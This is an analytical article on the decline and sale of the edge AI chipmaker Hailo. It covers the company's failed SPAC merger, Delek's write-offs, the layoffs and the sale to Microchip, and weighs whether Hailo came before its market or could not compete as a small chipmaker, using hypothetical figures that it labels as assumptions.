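Hailo hoped to get that money by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash to merge with a private business. The private company's shareholders receive shares in the merged company, which is listed and gets the cash that remains in the shell. SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Hailo to go public via SPAC merger* (2026) notes that this is faster than an ordinary listing and avoids the usual presentations to large investors. But the amount of cash is hard to predict, because a SPAC's investors can usually take their money back before the merger.

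Hailo signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding to merge with a SPAC. Neither the SPAC's name nor the amount Hailo hoped to raise became public. CTech dates the memorandum to March and Globes dates it to April. March is more likely, because CTech described the memorandum on 3 April, three days after Delek published the accounts that revealed the merger plan.

In those accounts, Delek also recorded a loss of NIS 242 million (Israeli shekels) for 2025 on its Hailo stake. It had valued the stake at NIS 412 million at the end of 2024 and at NIS 170 million, or about $55 million, a year later. Some websites that reposted the news gave the earlier figure as $412 million. That can't be right, because it would make all of Hailo worth $3.4 billion, almost three times its highest valuation.

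Dividing $55 million by 12.1% gives a value of about $455 million for all of Hailo, which fits the "less than $500 million" reported in the press. According to CTech, Delek started from offers from several SPACs and took off about 26%, for two reasons. Existing shareholders in a SPAC merger usually have to accept a lock-up, a period after the listing when they can't sell, and the price may fall before it ends. The merger would also take months to complete, delaying any sale further.

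If $455 million is the value after a 26% discount, the SPACs' offers valued Hailo at about $615 million. But Globes reported that the memorandum valued Hailo at less than $500 million. Either the SPAC in the memorandum offered less than the others, or Globes mistook Delek's discounted value for the price in the deal. CTech's wording supports the second explanation, because it applies the discount to the offers and gives a value below $500 million as the result.

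Neither reason for the discount covers the risk that the merger would fail, and that risk turned out to matter most. If Delek had allowed for a one-in-three chance of failure, with the shares worth nothing in that case, its estimate for the whole company would have dropped from $455 million to about $300 million.

Delek's next valuation of its investment in Hailo, at the end of March 2026, was NIS 197 million, up NIS 27 million. The increase is almost exactly the size of Delek's $9 million loan, worth about NIS 28 million at the exchange rate CTech used in April. Delek had most likely added the loan to its total investment and left the value of the shares about the same, so the increase probably didn't reflect better prospects for Hailo.

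| Date | Delek's valuation of its investment | Implied value of all of Hailo | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | NIS 412 million (about $113 million) | About $930 million | The 2024 funding round |
| End of 2025 | NIS 170 million (about $55 million) | About $455 million | SPAC offers less 26% |
| End of March 2026 | NIS 197 million (about $64 million) | About $455 million, if the increase was the loan | The same offers, plus the loan |
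| 8 June 2026 | Mostly written off | A small fraction of $455 million | Failure of the SPAC plan |

The first row already implies a value well below $1.2 billion. At $1.2 billion, Delek's 12.1% stake would have been worth $145 million, about $32 million more than Delek recorded. The gap may be because Delek had bought many of its shares in earlier rounds, and older shares often carry weaker rights than new ones.

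### The June layoffs and the sale

The SPAC plan collapsed within about ten weeks of becoming public. On 8 June, Delek told the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange that it would write off most of its investment in Hailo. Globes reported that Hailo had made no progress on the merger and had no other merger plans. Neither company publicly explained what had gone wrong.

Hailo announced the same day that about 110 of its 220 employees would leave, according to CTech's *Former unicorn Hailo cuts 50% of workforce amid funding pressure*. It should have had about 270 employees after the January layoffs, so some 50 more had apparently left since. They may have resigned as the company's trouble became clear, or the earlier totals may have counted staff differently.

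The company again described the layoffs as strategic. It said it needed fewer support staff because its chips had reached commercial maturity and outside distributors now handled much of the work with customers. But it also said a leaner company would give "potential investors or strategic buyers" more flexibility. At $250,000 a person, the cut would have saved about $2.3 million a month once severance was paid, which would have made Hailo cheaper for a buyer to take on.

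Hailo was now in a poor position to bargain. Any buyer could read that its merger had failed, that it had laid off half its staff and that its largest investor expected to lose most of its money. A buyer would have lost little by waiting, while Hailo had to keep paying salaries and interest. It signed with Microchip on 24 July, less than seven weeks after the layoffs.

The Hebrew version of Globes's first report on the talks, *The unicorn that drew the economy's most glittering investors* (Vaizberg, 2026), put the price at "a few tens of millions". This is slightly more precise than the English version and suggests the lower part of the range. The figure comes from the same anonymous sources.

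### Who bore the loss

When someone buys a company, lenders normally get their money before shareholders get anything. The shareholders don't necessarily split the rest in proportion to their stakes. In *The Cap Table*, a set of Hebrew slides for entrepreneurs at the Technion university, Hanuka (2025) warns that some shareholders receive very little even when a company sells for a high price.

The usual reason is a liquidation preference, a right to be repaid from a sale before ordinary shareholders. Venture investors typically buy preferred shares that carry this right, while founders and employees hold ordinary shares or options to buy them. In its simplest form, the preference lets investors take either what they paid or their percentage of the sale. If a company sells for far more than it raised, they take the percentage and the preference makes no difference. If it sells for less than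 it raised, they take their money back, which may leave nothing for anyone else.

Hailo hasn't published the rights attached to its shares, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a buyer pays $50 million, Hailo owes $12 million to lenders, and investors paid $340 million for preferred shares that all rank equally.

1. The lenders receive their $12 million first, leaving $38 million.
2. The preferred shareholders are entitled to $340 million, so they share the $38 million and get about 11 cents for each dollar they invested.
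3. The ordinary shareholders get nothing. Without the preference, a founder with 5% of all the shares would have received $1.9 million.

The outcome for investors depends heavily on the price, because the debt stays the same:

| Hypothetical price | Left after $12 million of debt | Return per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $18 million | 5 cents |
| $50 million | $38 million | 11 cents |
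| $90 million | $78 million | 23 cents |

Interest on the loans, advisers' fees, other debts and any bonuses for staff who stayed would reduce these amounts. The price would have had to reach $352 million for the preferred shareholders to get all their money back.

The order in which investors are repaid could matter as much as the price. New investors often insist on ranking ahead of earlier ones. If those who put in $120 million in 2024 had done so, they would have taken the whole $38 million in the $50 million example, or about 32 cents per dollar invested, and the investors behind the other $220 million would have received nothing. CTech's *Two Israeli startups raised half a billion dollars* suggests that late investors fare worst in sales like this one because they paid the highest prices. That is true when the proceeds are divided according to how many shares each investor owns. If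 investors have equal-ranking preferences instead, they all lose the same percentage of their money, and if the latest investors rank first, they lose the least.

CTech also blames very low interest rates for valuations that companies couldn't later justify. Low rates may explain Hailo's 2021 round but not its 2024 round, when US rates were above 5%. The AI boom is a more likely reason for investors' optimism in 2024, and Evertiq gave that reason at the time.

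Delek's later accounts are consistent with shareholders recovering very little. On 24 August, CTech's *Delek* page reported another Hailo-related write-off of $54 million. This was presumably the loss Delek had announced in June, recorded in its second-quarter accounts. At the exchange rate CTech used in April, $54 million is about NIS 167 million, which would leave NIS 30 million of the NIS 197 million investment. That is close to the value of Delek's loan with interest, so Delek may have expected to recover the loan and almost nothing on its shares. The match could be a coincidence, since a modest change in the exchange rate would shift the remainder by NIS 10 million or more.

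Delek's write-offs for 2025 and 2026 total about $131 million, more than it paid for its shares. It had invested $34.5 million by June 2021, and keeping its stake at about 12% through the 2024 round would have cost roughly another $15 million, for a total of about $50 million. On that estimate, more than half of the write-offs reversed paper gains that Delek had recorded as Hailo's valuation rose.

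Delek lost NIS 122.3 million in the second quarter, according to Simply Wall St's *Delek Automotive Systems (TASE:DLEA) Stock Faces Earnings Reversal Despite Higher Revenue* (2026). The Hailo write-off was larger than that loss, so Delek would probably have made a profit without it. *Gil Agmon uses the fall in Delek Automotive to buy shares* (Gerstenfeld, 2026), published in Hebrew by Globes, reported that Delek's shares had fallen about 67% from their most recent peak by late August. Hailo was only part of the reason, because Delek's car deliveries had also dropped by 42%. Agmon, who had lost money on Hailo through both Delek and his own investment, spent about NIS 148 million on more Delek shares, raising his holding from about 49% to 56%.

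## The view that Hailo came before its market

Slow adoption of on-device AI can't fully explain these losses. The explanation most favorable to Hailo is that it built a good product too early and ran out of money because makers of cameras, cars and robots adopted on-device AI more slowly than investors had assumed. Adoption was slow in some of Hailo's markets. But Ambarella, an American company that makes chips for cameras, probably earns more from edge AI in one quarter than Hailo's accelerators brought in over seven years.

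### The case for bad timing

Almost everyone who spoke to Globes during the sale talks agreed that the technology wasn't the problem. "They built a product for a market that would eventually come," one source said. Schwiger (2026), in *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce as It Seeks a Buyer*, had made a similar argument in June. Investors had expected nearly every camera, robot and connected device to run its own AI, but this was happening later than they had hoped.

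Factories can be slow to adopt AI chips even when the chips are good. ABI Research, a market research firm that assessed Hailo's prospects around 2021, pointed out that industrial equipment is built to last and expensive to replace, and that industrial companies have few people who can develop AI. Even with a faster chip, setting up cameras to spot faulty parts still requires someone to collect pictures of the faults, train a network on them, connect it to the production line and retrain it when the product changes.

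Globes and Schwiger both add that the success of large language models drew investors' money towards data centres. That would have made the wait harder, since a young company needs new funding until its sales grow. But the shift can't have mattered much before 2024, because Hailo raised $120 million in April of that year, 17 months after ChatGPT appeared.

Some of the people making this argument had reasons to prefer it. Globes's sources are anonymous, but any who had invested in Hailo or worked there could say they had backed excellent technology and been unlucky. Hailo was also negotiating its sale at the time, and a buyer would pay more for good engineers and a market about to grow than for a product customers had rejected. Schwiger, who writes for the Israeli electronics news site TechTime, had no obvious stake in the argument but gave no market figures to support it.

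Hailo's own statement in June only partly fits the theory. Danon, its chief executive, predicted "tens of millions" of AI-powered connected devices, drones and robots in the coming years, which puts the main demand in the future. But CTech reported from the same announcement that Hailo's accelerators had already reached "significant commercial scale". If so, at least part of the market already existed. Hailo was looking for a buyer or investor, so it had an interest in making both claims.

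### From a design win to a sale

A chip company can wait years for revenue from even a keen customer. After choosing a chip, a supplier of car electronics designs a circuit board around it, adapts its software and tests the result for heat, vibration and safety. A carmaker then has to put the finished unit into a new model, and that model has to sell. Until production starts, the chip company sells little more than samples, and the supplier can still drop the chip.

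Hailo's best-documented automotive design win shows how this can go wrong. In January 2024, Hailo announced that iMotion, a Chinese supplier of driver-assistance systems, had chosen the Hailo-8 for its iDC High, a controller that combines images and other data from a car's sensors (Hailo, 2024). The Hailo-8 was to work alongside a main processor from the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, the R-Car V4H. A Chinese carmaker was due to begin mass production in the second half of that year. When the deal was announced, the Hailo-8 had been on the market for almost five years.

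iMotion's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that the iDC500, a controller based on the V4H, entered production in 2025. The iDC500 is probably the iDC High renamed, because both use the V4H and build a bird's-eye view of the car's surroundings. If so, production started later than planned.

The iDC500 may not contain a Hailo chip. iMotion describes its software as running on the Renesas processor and doesn't mention an accelerator there. The V4H has its own AI circuitry, so iMotion could have saved money by leaving out the Hailo-8. It had good reason to cut costs, since its gross margin in 2025 was only 1.5%.

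The sales were probably small in any case. iMotion's entire range of self-developed iDC controllers brought in RMB 196 million in 2025, or about $29 million. Even if all of that had come from the iDC500 and a tenth had gone to Hailo, Hailo would have received $2.9 million. TechInsights' *First Supply Win for Renesas R-Car V4H SoC* (2026) also suggests low volumes. Renesas announced the V4H's first win, for the Toyota RAV4, only in February 2026, which would be odd if iMotion had already been buying the processor in large numbers.

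iMotion's own business, meanwhile, was growing in volume. In the first four months of 2026 it sold more than 148,400 products, over three times as many as a year earlier, according to KrASIA's *iMotion revenue jumps as product volume triples on new OEM nominations*. But in January 2025 it had signed a cooperation agreement with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip company, and it designed its next three controllers around Horizon's chips. The first car with one of them, Chery's iCar V27, went on sale in March 2026. The demand arrived about two years after Hailo's design win, and by then iMotion had chosen another company's chips for its new products.

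Partnerships with other chipmakers are even further from a sale. Hailo had earlier teamed up with NXP, a large supplier of car chips, to offer an NXP processor combined with up to two Hailo-8s. Hailo would earn money from this only if a maker of car electronics chose the design and then got it into a car.

### How much Hailo sold

Hailo said in June 2026 that it had sold more than 500,000 accelerators. The Hailo-8 came out in May 2019, so average sales were about 70,000 a year, though they were probably higher in the later years. The number comes from a statement aimed partly at buyers and seems to leave out the Hailo-15 vision processors.

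Hailo hasn't published its revenue, but the number of units allows a rough estimate. As a guide to prices, Raspberry Pi's add-ons cost $70 at launch with a Hailo-8L, $110 with a Hailo-8 and $130 with a Hailo-10H and its memory. Hailo received only part of that, because the price also covers the circuit board, its assembly, and the margins of Raspberry Pi and the shop. Modules for industrial computers can sell for more. The average prices in this table are assumptions.

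| Assumed average price | What it would mean | Revenue from 500,000 units | Share of the $344 million raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Mostly large orders at a steep discount | $10 million | 3% |
| $40 | Hailo gets a little over half the price of the cheapest add-on | $20 million | 6% |
| $70 | Hailo gets the full price of the cheapest add-on | $35 million | 10% |
| $110 | Hailo gets the full price of the Hailo-8 add-on | $55 million | 16% |
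| $200 | Mostly industrial modules and cards | $100 million | 29% |

Hailo's total revenue from accelerators was probably between $20 million and $55 million, before paying the factory that made the chips. To match the money it had raised, Hailo would have needed average revenue of $688 per accelerator, also before manufacturing costs. If it had sold half of all its accelerators in a single year at $70 each, its revenue from them that year would have been $17.5 million. Press counts of its peak staff range from about 250 to just over 300, and even 250 people would have cost about $62.5 million a year at the $250,000 each assumed earlier.

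Low revenue is what the timing argument predicts, but it is also what one would expect if customers had been buying from someone else.

### Raspberry Pi as a sales channel

Raspberry Pi began selling its first Hailo add-on, the AI Kit, in June 2024. Anyone could buy a Hailo chip for $70, while most chip companies at this level deal mainly with businesses. The aim was for an engineer to buy a kit, build a prototype at home or at work, and later persuade an employer to order chips by the thousand. The deal announcement in TechTime's *Microchip to Acquire Hailo* calls the Raspberry Pi users, the developer website and the forum a "demand-generation engine".

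This is plausible, but it takes as long as any other design win. A company that started designing a product with the AI Kit in the summer of 2024 might have been just reaching production when Hailo needed its emergency loan in January 2026. The timing argument is fairly strong here, because Hailo had less than two years to turn these users into large customers.

The channel's drawback is that some buyers are hobbyists who want only one accelerator. The more of the 500,000 units they bought, the lower Hailo's average price probably was, and the fewer chips went into products that would lead to repeat orders. Hailo hasn't published how many units went to hobbyists. The computer maker ASUS's USB accelerator, built around the Hailo-10H, had similar appeal because it let people add AI to a computer they already owned.

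### Where the customers went

Hailo's customer count appears to have fallen sharply. In April 2024, Evertiq reported more than 300 customers, including Schneider Electric, Dell and ABB. In July 2026, Microchip gave a figure of more than 100 "current" customers, and Globes reported "dozens".

The word "current" may explain much of the difference. The 2024 figure could include every company that had ever bought a chip, even for a test, while Microchip probably counted only those still buying. Hailo said in 2024 that its chips were "deployed" by more than 300 customers, which suggests more than testing, but companies use that word loosely.

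Sales through other companies make the counts harder to compare. By 2026 Hailo was leaving more of its sales and support to distributors. A camera maker that switched to buying from a distributor might disappear from Hailo's list while ordering as many chips as before. Some customers were themselves intermediaries. ABI Research describes partnerships with Taiwanese makers of industrial computers, such as Lanner Electronics, and an earlier one with Foxconn and Socionext on a small computer for analysing video. Such a company can offer a Hailo chip as an option in its catalogue and sell very few.

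Hailo probably lost some customers outright too. The January layoffs and the reports of a cash shortage in April gave buyers a reason to worry, because a manufacturer planning to build the same camera for five years needs a supplier that will last that long.

Whichever count is right, few customers can have bought in large quantities. Over seven years, 500,000 accelerators average about 1,700 per customer if there were 300 customers, or 5,000 (roughly 700 a year) if there were 100. One or two customers may have bought far more than the average, but the rest would then have bought even less.

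Globes reported that Hailo relied on East Asia, and especially China, which is also hard to tell from the well-known Western names from 2024. Selling in China made sense because the country makes a large share of the world's security cameras and cars. But China also has its own AI chip suppliers, and iMotion's move to Horizon shows the risk of losing customers to them. Losing a few Chinese manufacturers this way would have hurt Hailo badly even if demand for edge AI in China kept rising.

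### Whether the market was missing

ABI Research's forecast shows how large a market investors could expect. The firm expected companies to ship 21.4 million smart gateways (boxes that connect machines, cameras or sensors to a network) in 2025, close to 60% of them with a machine-learning chip. That would be about 12.8 million gateways with AI in one year, more than 25 times the number of accelerators Hailo sold in its whole history.

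Without a matching count of actual shipments, nobody can say how far off the forecast was. But it would have to be extremely wrong to explain Hailo's sales by itself. Even a tenth of the AI gateways ABI expected would be 1.28 million in one year, more than twice Hailo's total. Hailo would have had to share that market with Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google, which ABI already listed as competitors.

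iMotion reported that about 66% of cars in China had integrated driver-assistance systems in 2025, up about 10 percentage points from a year earlier. If that applies to all 30 million passenger vehicles sold, it is about 20 million cars. Many of these systems are simple and run on a chip with AI built in, so they don't need a separate accelerator. Still, iMotion alone delivered more than 388,000 driver-assistance products that year, over three quarters of the number of accelerators Hailo had sold since 2019. On-device AI in cars therefore already had a market in China, where Hailo had many of its customers.

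Cameras are an even better test, because they were central to Hailo's business from the start. Ambarella sells vision processors for security cameras, cars and drones. Ambarella (2025) reported record revenue for the quarter ending in October 2025 and its sixth record in a row for edge AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Edge AI in Security and Robotics Powers Record Revenue for Ambarella* (2025) listed Motorola's Avigilon brand and the security company Verkada among the buyers. Edge AI chips made up 80% of Ambarella's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Ambarella Hits Record Revenue on Strong Edge AI Chip Demand* (2026).

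Ambarella kept growing, though more slowly, while Hailo was failing. Its revenue was $108.1 million in the quarter ending in July, up 13.2% from a year earlier (Ambarella, 2026), and $115.2 million in the next quarter, up 6.2% (Faisal, 2026). If edge AI still made up 80% of revenue, it brought in about $92 million in the later quarter. To earn that much in seven years, Hailo would have had to sell its accelerators for an average of about $184 each.

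Ambarella then forecast sales of only $70 million to $75 million for the quarter ending in January 2027, because customers were cutting orders as memory became scarce and expensive. This shows that demand for edge AI chips can drop suddenly for reasons unrelated to interest in AI. The expected drop doesn't help explain Hailo's failure, since Ambarella's sales were still growing in the quarter when Hailo agreed to be sold.

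The comparison with Ambarella is imperfect because Ambarella was already selling video chips to camera makers before AI became common, so it could offer AI as an upgrade to existing customers. Hailo had to persuade those companies to add a second chip or switch suppliers. Ambarella's sales therefore prove that camera makers were buying on-device AI, but not that a newcomer could easily have won the business.

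They also make a narrower argument about timing, that Hailo may have been too late in cameras with the product customers wanted most. Many camera makers wanted a single chip that did everything, but Hailo offered only accelerators until it launched the Hailo-15 in March 2023. Design wins take a long time, so the new chip had little time to earn money before the company ran short of cash.

### Whether robots and drones could still bring the demand

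Defenders of the timing argument can reply that cameras and cars were never going to be the largest market. A security camera with a weak AI chip can still record video, but a drone that has to avoid a tree needs a fast answer on very little power, and Hailo's chips do this well. Ambarella also expects drones and robots to bring growth. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Ambarella is aiming at an edge AI market of $12.9 billion by its 2031 financial year, though Ambarella sells these chips and so has the same interest in a large forecast as Hailo did.

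If Danon is right and manufacturers build 20 million such devices, and 5% of them use a $40 Hailo chip, Hailo would sell a million chips for $40 million. That would be twice as many chips as it had ever sold, but the revenue would equal only 12% of the money it had raised. To do much better, Hailo would need a far larger share or a much higher price, and others are already competing in this market. iMotion, for example, has launched a robot computer built on a Chinese chip.

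Hailo's earlier predictions are another reason for caution. Around 2021 it expected wide use of its chips in smart cities, shops and factories. In 2024 the head of its Japanese business called driver assistance "a key area of growth". By June 2026, Schwiger listed robots, drones, defence and connected devices as target markets and did not mention cars. Robots may prove a better market, but a manufacturer that chose a Hailo chip that month might not ship in volume until 2028, when newer chips would be available.

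## The view that a small independent chipmaker could not keep up

A second explanation of Hailo's failure is that a small company selling only edge AI chips couldn't afford to keep developing them while investors favoured data centres and large suppliers built AI into processors that customers were already buying. By 2026 Hailo had no other products, or investors willing to wait, to help it withstand slow sales. Competition from the large suppliers is the most convincing part of this explanation. Cost and lack of capital explain less, because Hailo had raised more than the average AI chip start-up, and Kinara, a rival with less than a sixth of Hailo's funding, sold for $307 million.

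### The cost of each new chip

A chip company pays for years of design, simulation and testing before it sells anything. Globes put the cost of each generation at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and one of its sources said companies lose money very quickly.

Published estimates vary just as widely. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* puts the cost of designing a chip at $175 million on a 10-nanometre process, $300 million at 7 nanometres and $540 million at 5. A smaller nanometre figure means a newer generation of manufacturing technology, which fits more circuits into the same area.

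Start-ups rarely spend anything like that. The research firm SemiAnalysis says real design costs are "nowhere close" to McKinsey's estimates. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, says such estimates run high because they assume a company designs a large chip from scratch. A start-up licenses standard parts, such as the processor core, and designs only the part that makes its chip different.

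The Hailo-8 probably uses a 16-nanometre process, which was common for such chips in 2019. *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* (Adrian, 2025), an article on a circuit-board maker's website, reports that the estimated design cost for that generation dropped from about $310 million to $106 million. *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, an older Semiconductor Engineering article, puts it at $20 million to $50 million for a company with many existing designs to reuse.

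Hailo's early history supports the low end. Globes' *Hailo launches AI deep learning chip to challenge Intel, Nvidia* reports that the company had raised only about $26 million when it launched the Hailo-8, so getting the chip to that point can't have cost much more. In Arm's *For Hailo, Design Flexibility Is Make or Break*, Hailo describes building a prototype around an Arm processor core with no upfront licence fee, then using the prototype to help raise $16 million. The $26 million doesn't cover the work a chip still needs between launch and mass production, and Danon was already planning to raise tens of millions more for development and sales staff.

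Those staff probably cost Hailo far more than any single chip design. The $725 million estimate that Shilov discusses includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design before manufacture). Together these make up 65% of the total, and most of that money pays engineers. Hailo had to keep its compiler working with new kinds of neural network even in years when it launched no chip.

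The 2021 and 2024 funding rounds raised $256 million, enough for about four years of payroll at the $62.5 million a year estimated earlier. According to Peddie, Hailo closed the first round in October 2021. It needed an emergency loan in January 2026, a little over four years later. The two periods match partly by coincidence, because Hailo also had some revenue, some older cash and factory bills to pay. Still, Hailo could have run out of money without an extravagant chip project.

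Globes's sources also blamed rising prices at factories in Taiwan, but Hailo made too few chips for factory prices to matter much. If each of its 500,000 accelerators cost $20 to make, a 20% increase would have added $2 million over seven years, which is less than two weeks of Hailo's payroll. SemiMedia reported in June 2026 that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, might charge more for its 3-nanometre process, but that process is far more advanced than the one Hailo probably used.

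Costs that a company pays once per design are harder on a small producer. One of them is the mask set, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuits. SemiAnalysis points out that its price has risen much faster than the price of silicon wafers. If a company charges $40 for a chip and pays the factory $20, each sale leaves $20 towards recovering these one-time costs.

| Design cost | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed to recover it |
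|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Low end of Semiconductor Engineering's range | 1 million |
| $50 million | High end of the same range | 2.5 million |
| $106 million | Adrian's lower figure for a 16-nanometre chip | 5.3 million |
| $300 million | McKinsey's figure for a 7-nanometre chip | 15 million |

On these assumptions, Hailo's total sales would have recovered $10 million, half the cost of the cheapest design in the table. CDRinfo reported an old Semico Research estimate of the same order, that a $20 chip on a 20-nanometre process had to sell 9.2 million units to break even.

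Every chip company faces high design costs, including the successful ones. These costs raise the number of chips a company must sell, but they don't explain why Hailo sold so few.

### Where investors put their money

Hailo could have survived low sales for longer if investors had kept funding it, but large funding rounds from the past year or so suggest that they preferred chips for data centres. *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion* (Harold, 2026) reports the largest round cited here. *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) covers Euclyd, a Dutch start-up, and mentions d-Matrix, whose chips compete with Nvidia's. Axelera, another Dutch company, is a partial exception. *Edge AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250M+ funding round* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes its main product at the time as a chip for robots and other edge devices.

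| Company | Announced | Amount | What the chips are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Matrix | November 2025 | $275 million | Inference in data centres |
| Axelera | February 2026 | More than $250 million | Edge devices, with servers to follow |
| Euclyd | September 2026 | More than €200 million (about $230 million) | Data centres |
| Tenstorrent | October 2026 | $1.5 billion | Mainly AI servers, plus designs for other chipmakers to license |

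The three companies aiming mainly at servers and data centres raised about $2 billion, eight times as much as Axelera, though the ratio is only a rough guide because it covers just a few prominent rounds. Other deals also suggest that more money goes to data-centre chips than to edge chips. EPFL's *IC spinoff Kandou AI raises $225M for faster AI infrastructure* describes another large round on the data-centre side. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for major assets of Groq, whose chips run language models in data centres (TechInsights, 2026), far more than anyone has paid for an edge chip start-up.

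But Hailo had not been short of money by the standards of its industry. In January 2026, Jon Peddie Research (2026), the firm Peddie founded, counted 120 AI chip start-ups that had raised more than $28.5 billion in total, an average of about $237 million. Hailo's $344 million was 45% above that average. Six of the start-ups had each raised over $1 billion, so the average for the other 114 was below $200 million.

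The capital argument therefore has to be about 2025 and 2026, when Hailo needed new money and couldn't get it. Peddie's article on the Hailo purchase offers an apparent counterexample but gets the dates wrong. It reports that Euclyd and Axelera both announced new rounds of more than $100 million in the week the sale closed. Euclyd (2026) announced its round on 15 September, six days before the closing. Axelera had raised its money in February, and its 15 September announcement was a product launch, as Peddie (2026) had reported in *Axelera brings Europa into enterprise inference*. The error may have come from lists such as IO+'s *2026’s biggest Dutch funding rounds all point to AI* (2026), which put the two rounds side by side on 17 September.

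Euclyd is good evidence for the capital argument. It plans to sell complete systems for running large AI models, and its intended customers include hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centres. Blackwood (2026) reports in *Euclyd raises €200 million for AI silicon* that commercial hardware should arrive in about 2028. IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* notes that the company had not yet shipped its first silicon. Investors gave $230 million to a two-year-old company with no product in the same year that Hailo, which had sold half a million accelerators, was borrowing at 20% interest.

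Axelera is harder to reconcile with this view. It raised its $250 million only weeks after Hailo took the emergency loan, so investors were still willing to back a company that sold edge chips. The only chip Axelera was selling then was Metis, an edge accelerator that uses about 10 watts and processed fewer ResNet-50 images a second than the Hailo-8 in Baltieri and Peruzzi's test.

They were also backing a move towards data centres. Axelera had unveiled its second chip, Europa, in October 2025, and *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip* (Vels, 2026) describes it as a product for corporate servers. A third chip, Titania, is for data centres and supercomputers. *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (IO+, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $400 million and had supply contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for "AI factories",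 meaning large AI data centres. Europa also comes on a compact card for smaller computers, so Axelera hasn't left the edge market, but its newest products are mostly for bigger machines.

European politics also helped Axelera. *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026) reports an EU grant of up to €61.6 million for Titania and an application for hundreds of millions of dollars more, under a programme for technology the EU considers strategic. In *Axelera Raises $250M in Largest EU Semi Round Ever* (Ward-Foxton, 2026), Axelera's chief executive said investors were becoming more confident in European chip companies. Hailo had received €2 million from an EU research programme by its first launch, but as an Israeli company it could hardly present itself as Europe's alternative to Nvidia.

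Investors' preference for data centres is hard to separate from their opinion of Hailo. Anyone considering an investment in 2026 could see its seven years of modest sales and might have turned the company down in any market. Axelera reported more than 600 customers in September, several times as many as Hailo still had, though neither company's count shows how many chips those customers buy.

### Competing with an NPU the customer already has

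A camera or robot needs a main processor whether or not it uses AI, and more and more of those processors include an NPU. The Renesas processor in iMotion's car controller has one, as do some NXP and Qualcomm processors. If the built-in NPU is fast enough, a customer has no reason to buy a Hailo-8.

A chip like Qualcomm's QCS6490 is often fast enough for a single camera. In Baltieri and Peruzzi's test, it processed 238 images a second with ResNet-50, while a typical camera produces 30. The Hailo-8 was faster, but the extra speed adds little if the camera's existing chip can already analyse every image. More demanding networks would leave less spare capacity.

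The choice also depends on how many products a company makes. Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera whose processor has no NPU, and now wants to add AI. It can keep the processor and add an accelerator, or switch to a processor with an NPU. All the prices below are assumptions.

| | Add an accelerator | Move to a processor with an NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parts per camera | $40 for the chip, $4 for power components, board space and assembly | $8 for the better processor |
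| One-off software work | $0.5 million (two engineers for a year) | $2.5 million (ten engineers for a year) |
| Total for 10,000 cameras | $0.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Total for 100,000 cameras | $4.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Total for 1 million cameras | $44.5 million | $10.5 million |

The accelerator saves $2 million in software work because the camera's existing programs keep running on the old processor, but it costs $36 more per camera than the built-in NPU. The two options cost the same at about 56,000 cameras, and the NPU is cheaper beyond that.

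This is a problem for an accelerator company, because its product makes the most sense for the customers who buy the fewest chips. It would also help explain why Hailo sold so few accelerators per customer. If the manufacturer is designing an entirely new camera, it has to write software for some processor anyway, so the accelerator loses most of its $2 million advantage.

The Hailo-8 does not add the cost of a memory chip, but the Hailo-10H needs a separate one, such as those listed in Micron's *Chipset and logic partner*. Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026.

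A separate accelerator is still the better choice when the built-in NPU is too slow. A computer processing video from 20 cameras, each at 30 images a second, has to handle 600 images a second, which is within the Hailo-8's measured speed on ResNet-50 and far beyond the QCS6490's. Many factory PCs also have a spare slot but no NPU, and a plug-in module can add AI without replacing the computer. Intel promoted Hailo's cards for this purpose, advertising up to twice as many images per dollar as Nvidia's cards and five times as many per watt. Those are marketing figures, and they compare Hailo's cards with graphics cards rather than built-in NPUs, but the Hailo-8's test results make the claim about power plausible.

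Hailo responded with the Hailo-15 vision processor, which put the company in direct competition with others that had sold such chips for years. In *Hailo Releases Second-Generation Chip*, Joshi called it a late entrant to a crowded market with intense pressure on prices, and expected only a small percentage of cameras to use AI. Ambarella's later sales suggest that Joshi was too pessimistic about demand for AI, but the warning about competition seems to have been right.

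### Kinara and the other start-ups

Kinara, a Californian company that also sold separate AI accelerators, is the closest comparison. NXP agreed on 10 February 2025 to buy it for $307 million in cash and expected to close the deal in the first half of the year (NXP, 2025). The purchase closed on 27 October. NXP said Kinara's chips would expand what it could offer for AI in industrial equipment, connected devices and cars.

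NXP already had processors with built-in NPUs, so it evidently believed that some customers would also want a separate accelerator. It planned to sell Kinara's two chips alongside its existing range, according to *NXP Goes After LLMs at the Edge*. A large supplier can sell accelerators at lower cost than a start-up can, because its salespeople are already visiting customers to sell the main processor and its engineers can make sure the two chips work together before customers try them. Kinara's fate therefore suggests that accelerators have a market but that a company selling only accelerators is in a weak position.

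The deal probably hurt Hailo directly. NXP had been a Hailo partner, and after February 2025 it had much less reason to recommend another company's accelerator.

Kinara is also the best evidence against the idea that edge chips cost too much for a small company to develop. It had raised just $54 million since 2013, Data Center Dynamics reported, and had developed two chips. NXP paid 5.7 times that amount for it. Each investor's return depends on the terms of their shares, but overall this was a good result for a company in the same business as Hailo.

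It is harder to tell how small companies fare in the wider industry. In September 2026, Peddie counted 181 companies making AI processors, with 328 products. Other companies had bought 25, or about 14% if the 181 includes them, and only two had shut down. These figures at first suggest that small companies in the industry seldom fail.

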